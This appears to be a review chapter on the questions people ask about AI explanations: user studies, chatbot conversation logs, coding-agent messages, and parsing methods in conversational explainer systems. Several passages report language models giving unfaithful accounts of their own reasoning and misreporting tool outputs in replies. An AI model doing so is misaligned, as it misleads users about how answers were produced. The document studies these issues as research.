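### Questions about the explanation itself

People ask different questions once they have an explanation. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, showed participants a picture, an image classifier's label for it and a feature attribution marking the parts of the picture that mattered most. The attribution came from either LIME or Grad-CAM, which displays its scores as a coloured heatmap. Sixty students and university staff then chatted about the explanation with what they believed was an AI system, but a human expert typed the answers.

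The participants asked 397 questions. Almost half were about the explanation method, with 95 on basics such as what it was for and 91 on how it worked. Another 85 were about basic machine learning concepts, and 68 were about what such models can do and how accurate they are. In 42 questions, participants asked for other explanations or comparisons between methods, sometimes for a new case, such as a picture containing both fish and people. The remaining 16 were about how to read the diagram.

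Zhang and colleagues take this last figure to mean that the diagrams were fairly easy to understand, but their transcripts give reason to doubt this. Several participants thought that a heatmap recorded actual heat and that the classifier recognized animals by their temperature. One eventually realized the mistake and asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" Others thought that LIME was the model that had labelled the picture. People who misunderstand a diagram in this way may not ask about it, because they think they already understand it.

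The conversations helped participants choose the most accurate of three classifiers, a task they did before and after chatting by looking only at explanations of the classifiers' predictions. With LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 38% to 53% among those who chatted, and from 37% to 40% among those who spent 15 minutes rereading the explanation instead. With Grad-CAM, it rose from 82% to 92% among those who chatted and fell slightly among those who reread. In the autonomous car study, questioning a language model barely helped. Here, an expert answered the questions, and both the questions and the test were about the explanation.

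In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), where a language model gave the explanations, people again asked many questions about the explanation they had received. They also asked for new explanations and for comparisons between them. So a Titanic user might start with a what-if question, while someone who has just seen an unfamiliar heatmap is more likely to ask what it is. In both image studies, the task was to understand the explanation, which encouraged questions about it.

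The way people can ask questions also affects how many they ask. In a planning study, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), people who questioned a language model in their own words asked an average of 11.4 questions, while those who had to use templates asked 22.8. But the model often had to run several queries to answer one question, so the 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 queries. Among people who used their own words, those who asked more questions tended to end up with better plans.

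## What do people ask chatbots to explain?

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so Kim and colleagues ran an experiment on how these explanations affect people. They also collected the questions people still wanted to ask.

The 308 participants, all adults in the United States, each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they first saw a prepared reply from "Theta", a fictitious language model. Each participant's eight replies covered every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three clickable links. Participants then gave their own answer, and either wrote a follow-up question or said they were satisfied. Theta never replied to the follow-ups.

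The researchers generated the text with ChatGPT and found the links with Perplexity, an AI search engine, in July and August 2024, so the replies are typical of chatbots from more than two years ago. At that time, ChatGPT gave no sources for any of the experiment's questions, even with web access.

Participants wrote about 960 follow-up questions, going by the published rates. Kim and colleagues coded 200 of them, some under more than one heading.

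| What the follow-up asked for | Share of 200 | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| A fact directly related to the answer | 36.0% | Which NASA mission took a moon jellyfish to space |
| Something beyond the original question | 17.5% | The best time of year to dive at a sunken city |
| Sources, links, evidence or proof | 17.5% | What sources are you using for your answer? |
| Nothing specific, only doubt | 9.5% | Ok, that can't be right. Are you sure? |
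| An explanation of the answer | 5.5% | Reasons why it could be true |
| Why the fact is so | 4.5% | Why is the brain larger now? |
| How the model arrived at the answer | 3.5% | How did you make this determination? |
| An account of a mismatch with the sources | 3.5% | Why did one of your sources disagree with your statement? |
| Quotes or summaries of sources | 2.0% | Quotes that support the correct answer |
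| An account of a contradiction in the explanation | 1.5% | 213 isn't two thirds of 430 |
| The original question again | 1.0% | How long food takes to digest |

About 60% of the questions were follow-ups about the subject itself, like the hotel recommender users' questions about the pool. Even "why" questions were not always about the model. For example, "Why is the brain larger now?" is about human evolution, unlike "Why is my chance so low?" from the Titanic study, which is about a prediction.

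When people asked Theta to account for its answer, they mostly wanted sources. Of the 200 questions, 35 asked for sources, 11 asked for an explanation of the answer, and 7 asked how the model had arrived at it. The difference between 35 and 7 is too large to be due to chance, though the difference between 11 and 7 could be.

The lack of sources in half the replies does not by itself explain why people asked for sources more often than for explanations. Half the replies also had no explanation, and about 70% of all follow-up questions came after one of those, compared with 62% after a reply without links. If people had simply asked for whatever was missing, they would have asked for explanations at least as often as for sources.

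The subject matter is a better reason for caution. The questions came from two National Geographic Kids books of odd facts, and a person can check on one reliable web page whether a cockroach went to space before a moon jellyfish. People who ask a chatbot whether to accept a job or how to word an apology can't look up the answer that way, so they may care more about the chatbot's reasons. Kim and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not apply to uses such as writing and generating ideas.

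### Is a source an account of the model's process?

Read literally, "What sources are you using for your answer?" is a question about how the model produced its answer. Before their experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and interviewed them. One interviewee said that a citation is itself an explanation because it implies that the information came from the cited source. In the experiment, however, the researchers attached Perplexity's links to text that ChatGPT had written separately. The links could justify Theta's answers but had played no part in producing them, and participants had no way of knowing this.

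People may also ask little about the model's process because they think they have already seen it. Nine of the 16 thought ChatGPT's replies were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers, although such accounts are often unfaithful. Some were convinced by the step-by-step layout of its maths solutions. Others rejected outright the idea that the replies were faithful, and one said that the system had learned "to provide answers that look like an explanation" because people find those useful. The 3.5% could therefore include few people who are happy with an explanation they have misunderstood or who think asking is pointless.

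### What explanations and sources do to people's judgement

The experiment also shows what happens when people get an explanation or some sources without having to ask.

| Theta's reply | Follow-up asked, Theta right | Follow-up asked, Theta wrong | Participant correct, Theta right | Participant correct, Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71.4% | 65.3% | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 28.2% | 27.6% | 78.2% | 17.2% |
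| With sources | 34.4% | 47.1% | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 12.7% | 25.6% | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Participants did badly when Theta was wrong partly because the researchers had deliberately picked hard questions, which fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly.

Explanations cut the rate of follow-up questions by more than half, and by about as much when Theta was wrong as when it was right, so they evidently satisfied people even when the answer was wrong. They also made people more likely to agree with Theta in both cases, which helped when it was right and led to overreliance when it was wrong. In the latter case, explanations lowered people's accuracy only slightly, from 21.8% to 17.2%, but also made them more confident in their wrong answers. Their average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7.

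Participants rejected wrong answers more often when the answers came with sources alone than with any other type of reply. Sources also reduced follow-up questions, but less so when the answer was wrong and people had reason to ask.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The links probably helped, since they tended to lead to accurate pages, but careful people may also be more likely to click. Several participants wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible, and one called their absence "a red flag". So someone who asks for a source may not intend to read it, and a bad link could reassure them as much as a good one.

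The best display depends on how often the model is right. By the table's figures, people answer correctly more often with an explanation and sources than with an explanation alone, whatever the model's accuracy. Sources alone do better than both together only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. This calculation assumes that people would treat a better model as they treated Theta, which was right half the time but didn't disclose this. Still, it suggests that a chatbot that is usually right should give both an explanation and sources, even though the explanation will make its errors more convincing.

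An explanation can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues had generated for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, but gave the figures as 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent, and still agreed with 69.7% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves.

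### Does asking help?

Unlike participants in the experiment, the 16 people who used ChatGPT could get replies to their follow-ups. Each worked through three questions, first in their own way and then again with a list of sample prompts, including one that asked for sources. Few asked for sources the first time, and ChatGPT gave them in 17 of 48 attempts, compared with 30 of 47 once people had the list. Like the XAI Question Bank, the list changed what people asked.

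The extra questions rarely changed people's answers. In 44 of the 47 repeated attempts, people submitted the same answer as before, and in the other three they changed a wrong answer to a right one. Their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell. Across both rounds, people answered correctly in 11 cases where ChatGPT had been wrong, and in seven of those they had checked sources. For example, ChatGPT calculated how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, but it used the wrong board size. One participant accepted the result until they checked the sources and found the mistake.

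Other features of a conversation can discourage people from questioning an answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. They also more often accepted recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements (52% against 39%). A company that counts follow-up requests as a sign of confusion might therefore mistake less checking by users for an improvement in its chatbot.

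Having the sources available doesn't guarantee that people will spot a mistake either. In a pilot for the same study, 21 people each saw an answer that contradicted its own source, and only one identified the error.

### Checking and challenging in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed two large collections of real conversations to see what people type when no experiment is prompting them for follow-up questions. From ShareChat, which contains conversations that users had made public, they used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded. The two collections yielded 489,283 pairs, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message.

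A language model sorted the users' messages into three categories. *Checking* means asking for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation. *Challenging* means disputing the answer or proposing a different one. *Accepting* means carrying on without doing either. For example, if a chatbot says that grant applications close on Friday, a user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, and one who replies that the notice gives Monday as the deadline is challenging. A message that does both counts as challenging. The researchers excluded pairs in which the chatbot had made no checkable claim or the user had not engaged with it, which left 368,644 pairs.

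Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). One person relabeled a sample without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels. The reviewer did not estimate how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

The paper's supplement gives separate rates for checking and challenging, broken down by what the user did one message earlier. These percentages include messages that did not engage with a checkable claim.

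| Previous message | Next message checks | Next message challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| Checked it | 21.9% | 17.4% |
| Challenged it | 10.4% | 34.6% |
| Did not engage with a checkable claim | 6.5% | 9.4% |

Users were more likely to say that the chatbot was wrong than to ask it to support its answer, except just after a check. In Kim and colleagues' sample, requests for sources or explanations were instead about twice as common as expressions of doubt or disagreement. The difference makes sense because people who ask for help with their own program or essay often know enough to see that something is wrong, whereas Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer.

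How often users question answers also varies widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five usable pairs, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when the user first asked for technical help (14.0%) than for help with writing (5.2%). Few conversations are therefore close to the average of 28.7%.

### What the logs leave out

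The label "checking" would cover "What is your source?", "How did you work that out?" and "Are you sure?", which Kim and colleagues counted separately. The finding that people want sources more than an account of the model's process therefore cannot be confirmed from the logs, and is based on the coded sample from the experiment.

Explanation requests can also fall under the other labels. A message that proposes a concrete alternative counts as a challenge, so "Why Friday rather than Monday?" may well be one, even if the user only wants to understand. Questions that name an alternative, which Miller considers the normal form of a why-question, would then count as challenges. A request to explain a procedure can count as accepting if the user is building on the answer and does not doubt it.

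The sample is also limited to English conversations, and its WildChat part to users in the United States. It includes only answers that someone replied to, so it misses users who doubted an answer and looked it up elsewhere, or who closed the window. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had to state that they were satisfied if they did not want to ask anything, whereas silence in a log could mean satisfaction, indifference or disbelief.

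### Answers that mention evidence but don't show it

Biswas and Lin also examined the chatbots' answers that came before users' replies. In 31.9% of answers they found language that appealed to an outside authority, such as research, a report or experts. Only 1.33% contained a web address.

Both figures need some correction. The researchers detected appeals to authority by searching for set phrases, and when a person read about 20 of the matches, only two thirds were genuine. Correcting for this gives about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with a web address. That share, 1.33%, is probably too low, because chatbots may have displayed links in a side panel that the saved records lack. Still, a user who reads "research suggests" has no link to open and an obvious reason to ask which research is meant.

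Users questioned answers more often when they contained a web address. Relative to accepting an answer, users were 1.73 times as likely to check it and 1.86 times as likely to challenge it if it contained an address, after adjustment for topic, length and other differences. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, links reduced follow-up questions. The experiment is better evidence of what links do, because it assigned them at random. In real conversations, a chatbot is presumably more likely to give a link when the subject is disputed or the user has already asked for proof, and either would lead to more questions.

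There is no clear evidence in the logs that showing users the model's reasoning settles their doubts. Some records include text in which the model works through a problem before answering. Users challenged answers that included this reasoning more often than other answers in ShareChat, but less often in WildChat. The two collections differ in their users and mix of models, so either result is hard to interpret.

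### Looking for "why did you say that?"

Other studies of chatbot logs sort messages for other purposes, and their categories don't separate out explanation requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified WildChat messages to train models on users' reactions. Apart from opening requests, 40.40% of all messages were new requests, and 26.51% asked the chatbot to try again and said what was wrong. Another 4.77% asked it to try again without saying why, and 1.25% were positive feedback. None of these groups fits a request to explain an earlier answer, such as "Why did you say that?", well.

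*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) examined students' ChatGPT logs. One category covers requests to re-explain, simplify, expand or rephrase a reply, such as "write that in simpler words". In most of the examples, students wanted help understanding the subject, in one case Thomas Hobbes's assumptions, and showed no interest in how ChatGPT had produced its reply.

How researchers select messages can exclude explanation requests altogether. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) used about 140,000 WildChat conversations to study how almost 8,000 people phrased their requests over time. They analysed only the first message of each conversation, before the chatbot had said anything the user could ask about.

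### Questions to agents about their actions

Users have more to ask about with an AI agent than with a chatbot, because an agent takes actions as well as answering questions. A programmer might want to know why a coding agent deleted a file, and couldn't find that on a web page. If people ask for sources mainly to settle factual questions, they will probably ask agents for reasons more often than they ask chatbots.

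*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest relevant study, classified 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding assistants that can edit a project's files and run commands. About 19% of the messages sought information or advice, including questions about the developer's own project (8.19%), advice on what to do next (7.81%) and general technical questions (3.56%). Another 4% asked the assistant to check code or its results, for example whether the current version was correct.

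None of these groups isolates questions about why the assistant did something, but the data include such questions. One developer asked, "Why aren't you following @user-preferences.mdc right now?", referring to a file of instructions. Tang and colleagues reasonably give this as an example of a developer putting the assistant back on course, since the developer surely wanted it to follow the file. But the developer may also have wanted an answer, which would have helped to fix the problem if, for example, the assistant had been unable to find the file.

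The category of questions about the project does not separate general questions about software from requests for the assistant to explain its own work. For example, "How does the system determine the icon's latitude and longitude?" sounds like a general question, but if the assistant wrote that part of the software, the developer is asking it to explain what it did.

Tang and colleagues also left out command-line agents, such as Claude Code, partly because the logs mix people's messages with tool output. These agents plan and carry out many steps without supervision, so their users probably have the most unexplained actions to ask about.

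Two newer projects cover coding agents but focus on *pushback*, messages in which the user resists what the agent has done. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions from 707 software projects, divides pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates users based on recorded sessions. It does not count a request for an explanation as pushback, but it counts a question that doubts one of the agent's choices as a correction. Under this rule, "Why did you use a new library?" could be labelled either way, depending on whether the labeller thinks the user is curious or annoyed. Many of the questions to the autonomous car were also both complaints and requests for a reason.

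Designers of agents have started to list what an agent should explain. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a paper on agents that operate a computer's ordinary programs, lists the agent's reasoning and the information it consulted as things to consider. Jang and Sundar (2026) argue in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that an agent should show where each action came from and how uncertain it is. They add that when several agents work together, users should be able to see how the agents reached a decision, so that users don't mistake the agents' coordination for independent confirmation.

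These proposals come from design research and communication theory, not from counts of users' questions. Giving users everything they might ask about can also overwhelm them. Jang and Sundar observe that ChatGPT's agent mode already displays its actions step by step, but with too many steps for people to review, which may make them less willing to supervise it at all.

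## How does a conversational explainer turn a question into an explanation?

A conversational explainer is a dialogue system that answers questions about a model by running explanation methods on it. Users can phrase a request in their own words, and the system has to work out which method to run, on which case and with which settings.

### One request from start to finish

*CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) used the request "Top 3 important features for id 3!" to compare language models. The user is looking at a numbered set of texts that a model has processed, and wants to know which three parts of text number 3 most influenced the model's output.

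The explainer has to identify the *intent*, meaning the kind of request this is. Here it is feature attribution, which the system calls `nlpattribute`. It also has to fill the *slots*, the details that the operation needs: the case number, how many features to list and which attribution method to use. The user gave the first two but named no method, so the system should use its default. Turning a message into an intent with its slots filled is called *parsing*, and researchers call the correct result the *gold parse*. For this request it is:

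`filter id 3 and nlpattribute topk 3 default`

The program selects case 3, runs feature attribution on it with the default method and keeps the top three features. The parser has to work out that one three in the request identifies the case and the other sets the number of features, a difference that is obvious to a person.

The steps after that require no further understanding of language. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a system built for text classifiers, would score every word or piece of a word with an attribution method called Integrated Gradients, sort them by score and put the top three into a ready-made sentence. If the classifier had labelled an abusive tweet as hate speech, the reply might be that "fat", "ugly" and "liar" mattered most.

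In the CoXQL tests, seven language models each tried to parse the request with three strategies. All 21 attempts began correctly with `filter id 3 and nlpattribute` but went wrong after that.

| How the parse ended | Attempts | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `all default` | 11 | Lists every feature instead of three |
| `topk 3 lime` | 4 | Uses LIME, which the user did not ask for |
| `topk 3 attention` | 3 | Uses another method the user did not ask for |
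| `attention all` | 1 | Wrong method and every feature |
| `topk all` | 1 | No number and no method |
| `input_x_gradient topk` | 1 | Wrong method and no number |

A parse counted as correct only if it matched the gold parse exactly, but some mistakes matter more than others. A user who gets three features from LIME has roughly what they asked for, although another method might have ranked the features differently. A user who gets a score for every word has to pick out the top three themselves. Both mistakes are less serious than getting the intent wrong, for example by giving a counterfactual instead of an attribution. The models were much weaker than today's, so the table is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes parsers make than to how often they make them now.

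### Five ways to parse a message

The simplest strategy, *nearest neighbour*, needs a stock of example messages with known parses. A small language model converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. The explainer converts the user's message in the same way, finds the closest example and copies its parse. The copied parse always runs, but its details may be wrong. If the closest example asks for the top five features of case 12, the user gets an explanation of case 12, even if they asked about another case. The strategy also cannot combine operations in new ways, so it failed on every request that needed a new combination when Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*.

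In *guided decoding*, a language model writes a new parse one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt contains examples that resemble the user's message, and a grammar defines which parses are legal. At each step, the program sets the probability of every illegal token to zero. For example, CoXQL's grammar allows only `count` or `sample` after `mistake`, the operation for inspecting a model's errors. TalkToModel adapts its grammar to each dataset so the parser can use only that dataset's feature names. For numerical features, it allows only numbers from the user's message, which stops the parser from inventing an age limit.

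Guided decoding therefore always produces a parse the system can run, but that parse can still be wrong. Both `lime` and `attention` are legal endings for the request about case 3, and all seven models got the "top 3" right with this strategy and then added one of those methods. The model also has to write a legal parse when the system doesn't support the question, so unless the system has another way to reject it, the user may get a confident answer to a different question.

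Another problem is that the program selects the examples by similarity, so the prompt may include none for the operation the user wants. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses *multi-prompt parsing* to avoid this. The first prompt lists all the operations in simplified form, without slots, and the model picks one. The second prompt gives two to seven examples of that operation, and the model fills in the details. Given "What are the feature attributions for ID 42 based on the integrated gradients?", the model first outputs `nlpattribute`, then expands this to `filter id 42 and nlpattribute integrated_gradient`.

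However, missing examples were probably not the main cause of errors. Slack and colleagues checked the mistakes that one language model, GPT-J, made when its prompt contained ten examples. In five of the six groups of requests, fewer than 30% of the mistakes involved an operation that was missing from the examples. In the sixth, 54% did.

Multi-prompt parsing also had mixed results. It beat guided decoding with all five models in the LLMCheckup tests, by up to 29 percentage points. But in the CoXQL tests, which covered more operations, it did better with only one model of seven, tied with two and did worse with four. Because no grammar constrains the output, the models tended to add slots the user hadn't asked for, such as several performance measures instead of one. A wrong choice in the first step also makes the second step wrong.

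*Template checking* fixes some of these errors. After multi-prompt parsing, the program compares the result with the template for the chosen operation and with the user's message, and corrects slots that are misnamed, out of order or unsupported. With the largest model in the CoXQL tests, these checks raised the share of exact matches from 68% to 94%. They did not help with the request about case 3, for which all seven models produced `all default`. That output is well formed but ignores the user's "3".

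The newest of the five strategies, *guided multi-prompt parsing*, combines the two-step prompt with a grammar. Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing*, describe four steps:

1. The program averages the embeddings of all the training examples for each intent, which gives one typical embedding per intent.
2. It embeds the user's message, makes a shortlist of the closest intents and retrieves the most similar examples of each.
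3. The language model sees these examples and picks an intent, while a simple grammar restricts it to the names of real intents.
4. The model sees more examples of that intent and fills in the slots, while a second grammar allows only the slots that belong to it.

For "Show me 10 most important samples for ID 68", the shortlist might include both feature attribution and `influence`, which finds the training examples that most affect a prediction. "Important" suggests feature attribution but "samples" suggests `influence`, so it helps to give the model examples of both.

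This strategy beat the others in all four non-English languages tested, with each of three models. In English, it lost to multi-prompt parsing with two of the three models, and the researchers think the grammar made the models less flexible. The shortlist also brings back the problem multi-prompt parsing was supposed to solve, because the prompt has no examples of an intent that is left off the list.

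### Why the builders avoided free chat

All this effort is necessary because the builders of these systems chose, for several reasons, not to let a chatbot answer the user directly.

One reason is that a chatbot that has read only a classifier's input and output can only guess why the classifier chose a label. Most explanation methods have to run the model many times or use its internal values or training data. Feldhus and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that ChatGPT could not be connected to other models for this purpose. Chatbots in general no longer have this limitation, but a connected chatbot still has to use the connection instead of guessing.

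Another reason is reliability, since a program can execute an intent with its slots filled, and anyone can check whether that intent matches the request. Slack and colleagues also used templates for the replies, because they had high-stakes uses such as medicine in mind and feared that a language model would add false information.

The drawback is that somebody has to anticipate the requests. TalkToModel's builders wrote 687 templates, from which the system generates between 20,000 and 40,000 training examples for each new dataset. They also checked the grammar against 31 questions from the XAI Question Bank and found that it could express 30. They had left out social questions, such as what results other people get from the system, although Schmude and colleagues' participants asked many questions of this kind.

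### Four systems with fixed intents

| System | What it explains | How it parses | What users can request |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | Classifiers that use tables of data, for example to predict diabetes | A fine-tuned language model with guided decoding | 24 operations, including attributions, counterfactuals, what-if changes and summaries of errors |
| InterroLang | Text classifiers | One small model for the intent and another for the slots | Attributions, counterfactuals, similar examples, written rationales and more |
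| LLMCheckup | Language models that check facts or answer common-sense questions | The explained model itself, by guided decoding or multi-prompt parsing | 21 operations, including attributions, counterfactuals and rationales |
| XAgent | A model that rates credit applicants | Matching to a bank of known questions | Questions from the XAI Question Bank and definitions of terms |

TalkToModel also selects which attribution method to use. It computes attributions with four versions of LIME and with SHAP, another popular method, then tests each method's ranking of the features. It adds a little random noise to the top-ranked feature and measures how much the prediction changes on average, then does the same with the top two features together, and so on up to half the features. It normally uses the ranking with the highest total change, because disturbing the features that matter most should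 change the prediction most.

To test the whole system, Slack and colleagues recruited 45 health workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 machine learning professionals. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the model's prediction for a certain patient.

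| | Health workers, TalkToModel | Health workers, dashboard | Professionals, TalkToModel | Professionals, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 86.2% | 74.7% | 93.9% | 73.8% |
| Correct, of those answered | 91.8% | 66.1% | 100% | 62.5% |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, the health workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction, which required them to find the right tab, select the case and sort the features. The study is good evidence that typing a question is easier than searching through menus. It is weaker evidence of whether people understood the model, since most questions required them to look something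 up.

About 73% of the health workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future. Only 54% of the professionals said the same, despite their perfect score, and one said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

InterroLang extended this approach to models that detect hate speech, answer yes-or-no questions or classify remarks in a dialogue. It can ask for clarification when a slot is missing or several intents seem likely, and it takes "this sample" to mean the last case mentioned. Ten students tried it and rated 62.5% of the written rationales helpful, compared with 42% of the attributions for single predictions and 27% of the counterfactuals. The counterfactual generator often failed to find a change that reversed the prediction, so the low rating may reflect a poor tool more than a lack of interest in counterfactuals.

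The students' favourite type of explanation, the rationale, had the weakest connection to the classifier they were trying to understand. A separate language model was given the text and the classifier's label, and it wrote a reason that would fit.

In a second test, six people saw a text and a series of explanations, and guessed which label the classifier had given. They were right in 95% of cases with rationales, 91% with attributions and 85% with counterfactuals. But four of the six were authors of the paper, and they usually saw several types of explanation before guessing, so the scores don't show how much any one type helped. People can also often guess from the tweet alone whether a classifier will label it offensive.

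LLMCheckup uses a single language model to parse the request, perform the task, help explain its own output and reply to the user. This makes the system simpler to set up, and users can enter their own texts. Its developers tested how well it parsed requests and paraphrased texts, but ran no user study.

XAgent (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) handles uncertainty more openly than TalkToModel. It matches the user's message to a known question and estimates how likely the match is to be right. If the estimate is too low, it displays the five most similar questions and lets the user pick one, see more or rephrase. If a user asks how "this feature" affects the prediction without naming it, XAgent asks which feature they mean.

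XAgent also loosens the rule against free text. It uses the language model Llama 2 to reword its template-based replies, with instructions not to add or omit anything. Llama 2 also defines terms such as "accuracy" from its training. For these definitions, the builders say they prefer an inaccurate answer to none. Their 2024 paper includes no user study.

### Language models that call explanation tools

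Feldhus and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a language model could learn to call explanation methods directly and manage the whole conversation. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) takes this approach. SimXAI is a dialogue layer between the user and an existing system's explanation methods, and has no explanation methods of its own. It consists of one fairly small language model, trained to call functions, and a written description of each function it can call.

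The standard set has 11 functions, based on the XAI Question Bank. The table pairs each with a question the refused phone customer might ask.

| Function | Details it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `get_prediction` | Case | What did the model decide about me? |
| `get_global_explanation` | None | What do you look for in an applicant? |
| `get_local_explanation` | Case, predicted outcome | Why did you refuse me? |
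| `explain_why_not` | Case, expected outcome | Why didn't you accept me? |
| `explain_how_to_be_that` | Case and, optionally, desired outcome | What should I change? |
| `explain_how_to_still_be_this` | Case | What could change without affecting the result? |
| `explain_what_if` | Case | Would a higher income have helped? |
| `get_model_performance` | Performance measure | How often are you right? |
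| `get_data_information` | None | Whose records did you learn from? |
| `get_model_information` | None | What kind of model are you? |
| `get_output_information` | None | What does a score of 0.4 mean? |

The expected outcome in `explain_why_not` is what Miller calls the foil. Users often leave it out, so SimXAI needs a way to recover it and any other missing detail. If a message doesn't require a function, the language model answers from its own knowledge. Otherwise it picks a function and looks for the required details in the message, then in the earlier conversation. If a detail is still missing, it asks the user. It repeats this until it has every detail, then calls the function and writes a reply based on the result.

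Searching the conversation helps with follow-up questions, which the older systems handled with fixed rules. In one example, a user asked TalkToModel, "What if the glucose was 50?" and then "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and predicted diabetes. SimXAI took "it" to mean glucose, and the prediction was still no diabetes. TalkToModel's reply did mention the body mass index, but a user who skimmed it would have gotten the wrong answer.

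SimXAI chose the right function for between 86% and 96% of test messages, depending on the dataset. These figures are not comparable with the CoXQL scores, because they don't measure whether SimXAI also captured the details of the request. For example, "Top 3 important features for id 3!" would count as a success if SimXAI chose `get_local_explanation`. That function has no parameter for the number of features, so the language model would have to pick out the top three when it wrote its reply.

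### Faithful to the tool

When a language model writes the reply, it can misreport what the function returned, a risk that earlier builders largely avoided by using templates that copy the result. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured *response-to-tool faithfulness*, which is how accurately a reply preserves the function's output without unsupported additions. They wrote the correct function outputs for 71 questions by hand and judged whether SimXAI's replies kept to them. The replies did so 93.6% of the time for a model that classifies the sentiment of texts and 91.5% of the time for one that predicts heart rates.

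Nguyen and colleagues also reject the idea that users can catch such errors. They criticize ECHO, another explainer that calls tools, for relying on users to have the language model try again until they are satisfied. A plausible answer will probably satisfy users whether or not it is correct, as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

### What the user study measured

To test SimXAI with users, the researchers replaced TalkToModel's dialogue layer and left its data, diabetes model and explanation methods unchanged. Thirty members of the public used both versions, in random order, and answered nine multiple-choice questions with each.

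| | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Messages exchanged (turns) | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Time in the chat | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

Four in five participants preferred the version with SimXAI. Only the dialogue layer changed, so the improvement must come from better parsing, better replies or both.

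The low score for the original TalkToModel is surprising, since health workers using it in Slack and colleagues' study got 91.8% of their answers right. Slack and colleagues also reported that it failed to follow the conversation only six times in over 1,000 messages. But the two studies used different participants and different questions. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included questions that required several turns, such as asking for a patient's prediction if a feature rose to a certain value and then what would happen "if it is decreased". SimXAI is strongest on follow-ups like these. Because each team tested its own system with its own questions, the gap in everyday use could be larger or smaller than 33 points.

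The researchers also chose only questions that the system could answer. Participants had to find, for example, the number of features in the dataset, the most important feature for one patient, or the prediction if a value changed. They did not have to decide what to ask, and none of them asked for something the system lacked, as Titanic users did when they asked about nationality or race. An accuracy of 92.1% therefore means that people could get the system to report a fact it had. The study did not test how often the system would meet the requests that people bring themselves.

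An answer counted as correct in the study may also be false of the diabetes model. Suppose the model relied mainly on a patient's glucose level, but the attribution method wrongly ranked age first. SimXAI would report age, and its reply would count as faithful to the tool. A participant who then chose "age" as the most important feature would score a point. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the explanation methods. A better dialogue layer could not correct this error, because it receives only the attribution method's ranking.

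## What do the datasets of explanation requests contain, and do they cover other languages?

Developers of conversational explainers need example requests to train and test their parsers. The main English collection, CoXQL (Wang et al., 2024), contains 1,179 requests, each paired with its gold parse, the correct command for the system to run. The researchers wrote another 112 pairs by hand for testing.

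The requests are about a model that has processed a numbered set of texts. The parses use 31 intents, of which 23 are main operations and the other eight only select texts or combine commands.

| Group | Intents | What the user gets | Sample request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local prediction | 2 | The model's output for one text, or its confidence | What is the prediction for data point number 9130? |
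| Global prediction | 2 | The model's mistakes or its accuracy | Tell me the amount of data the model predicts falsely. |
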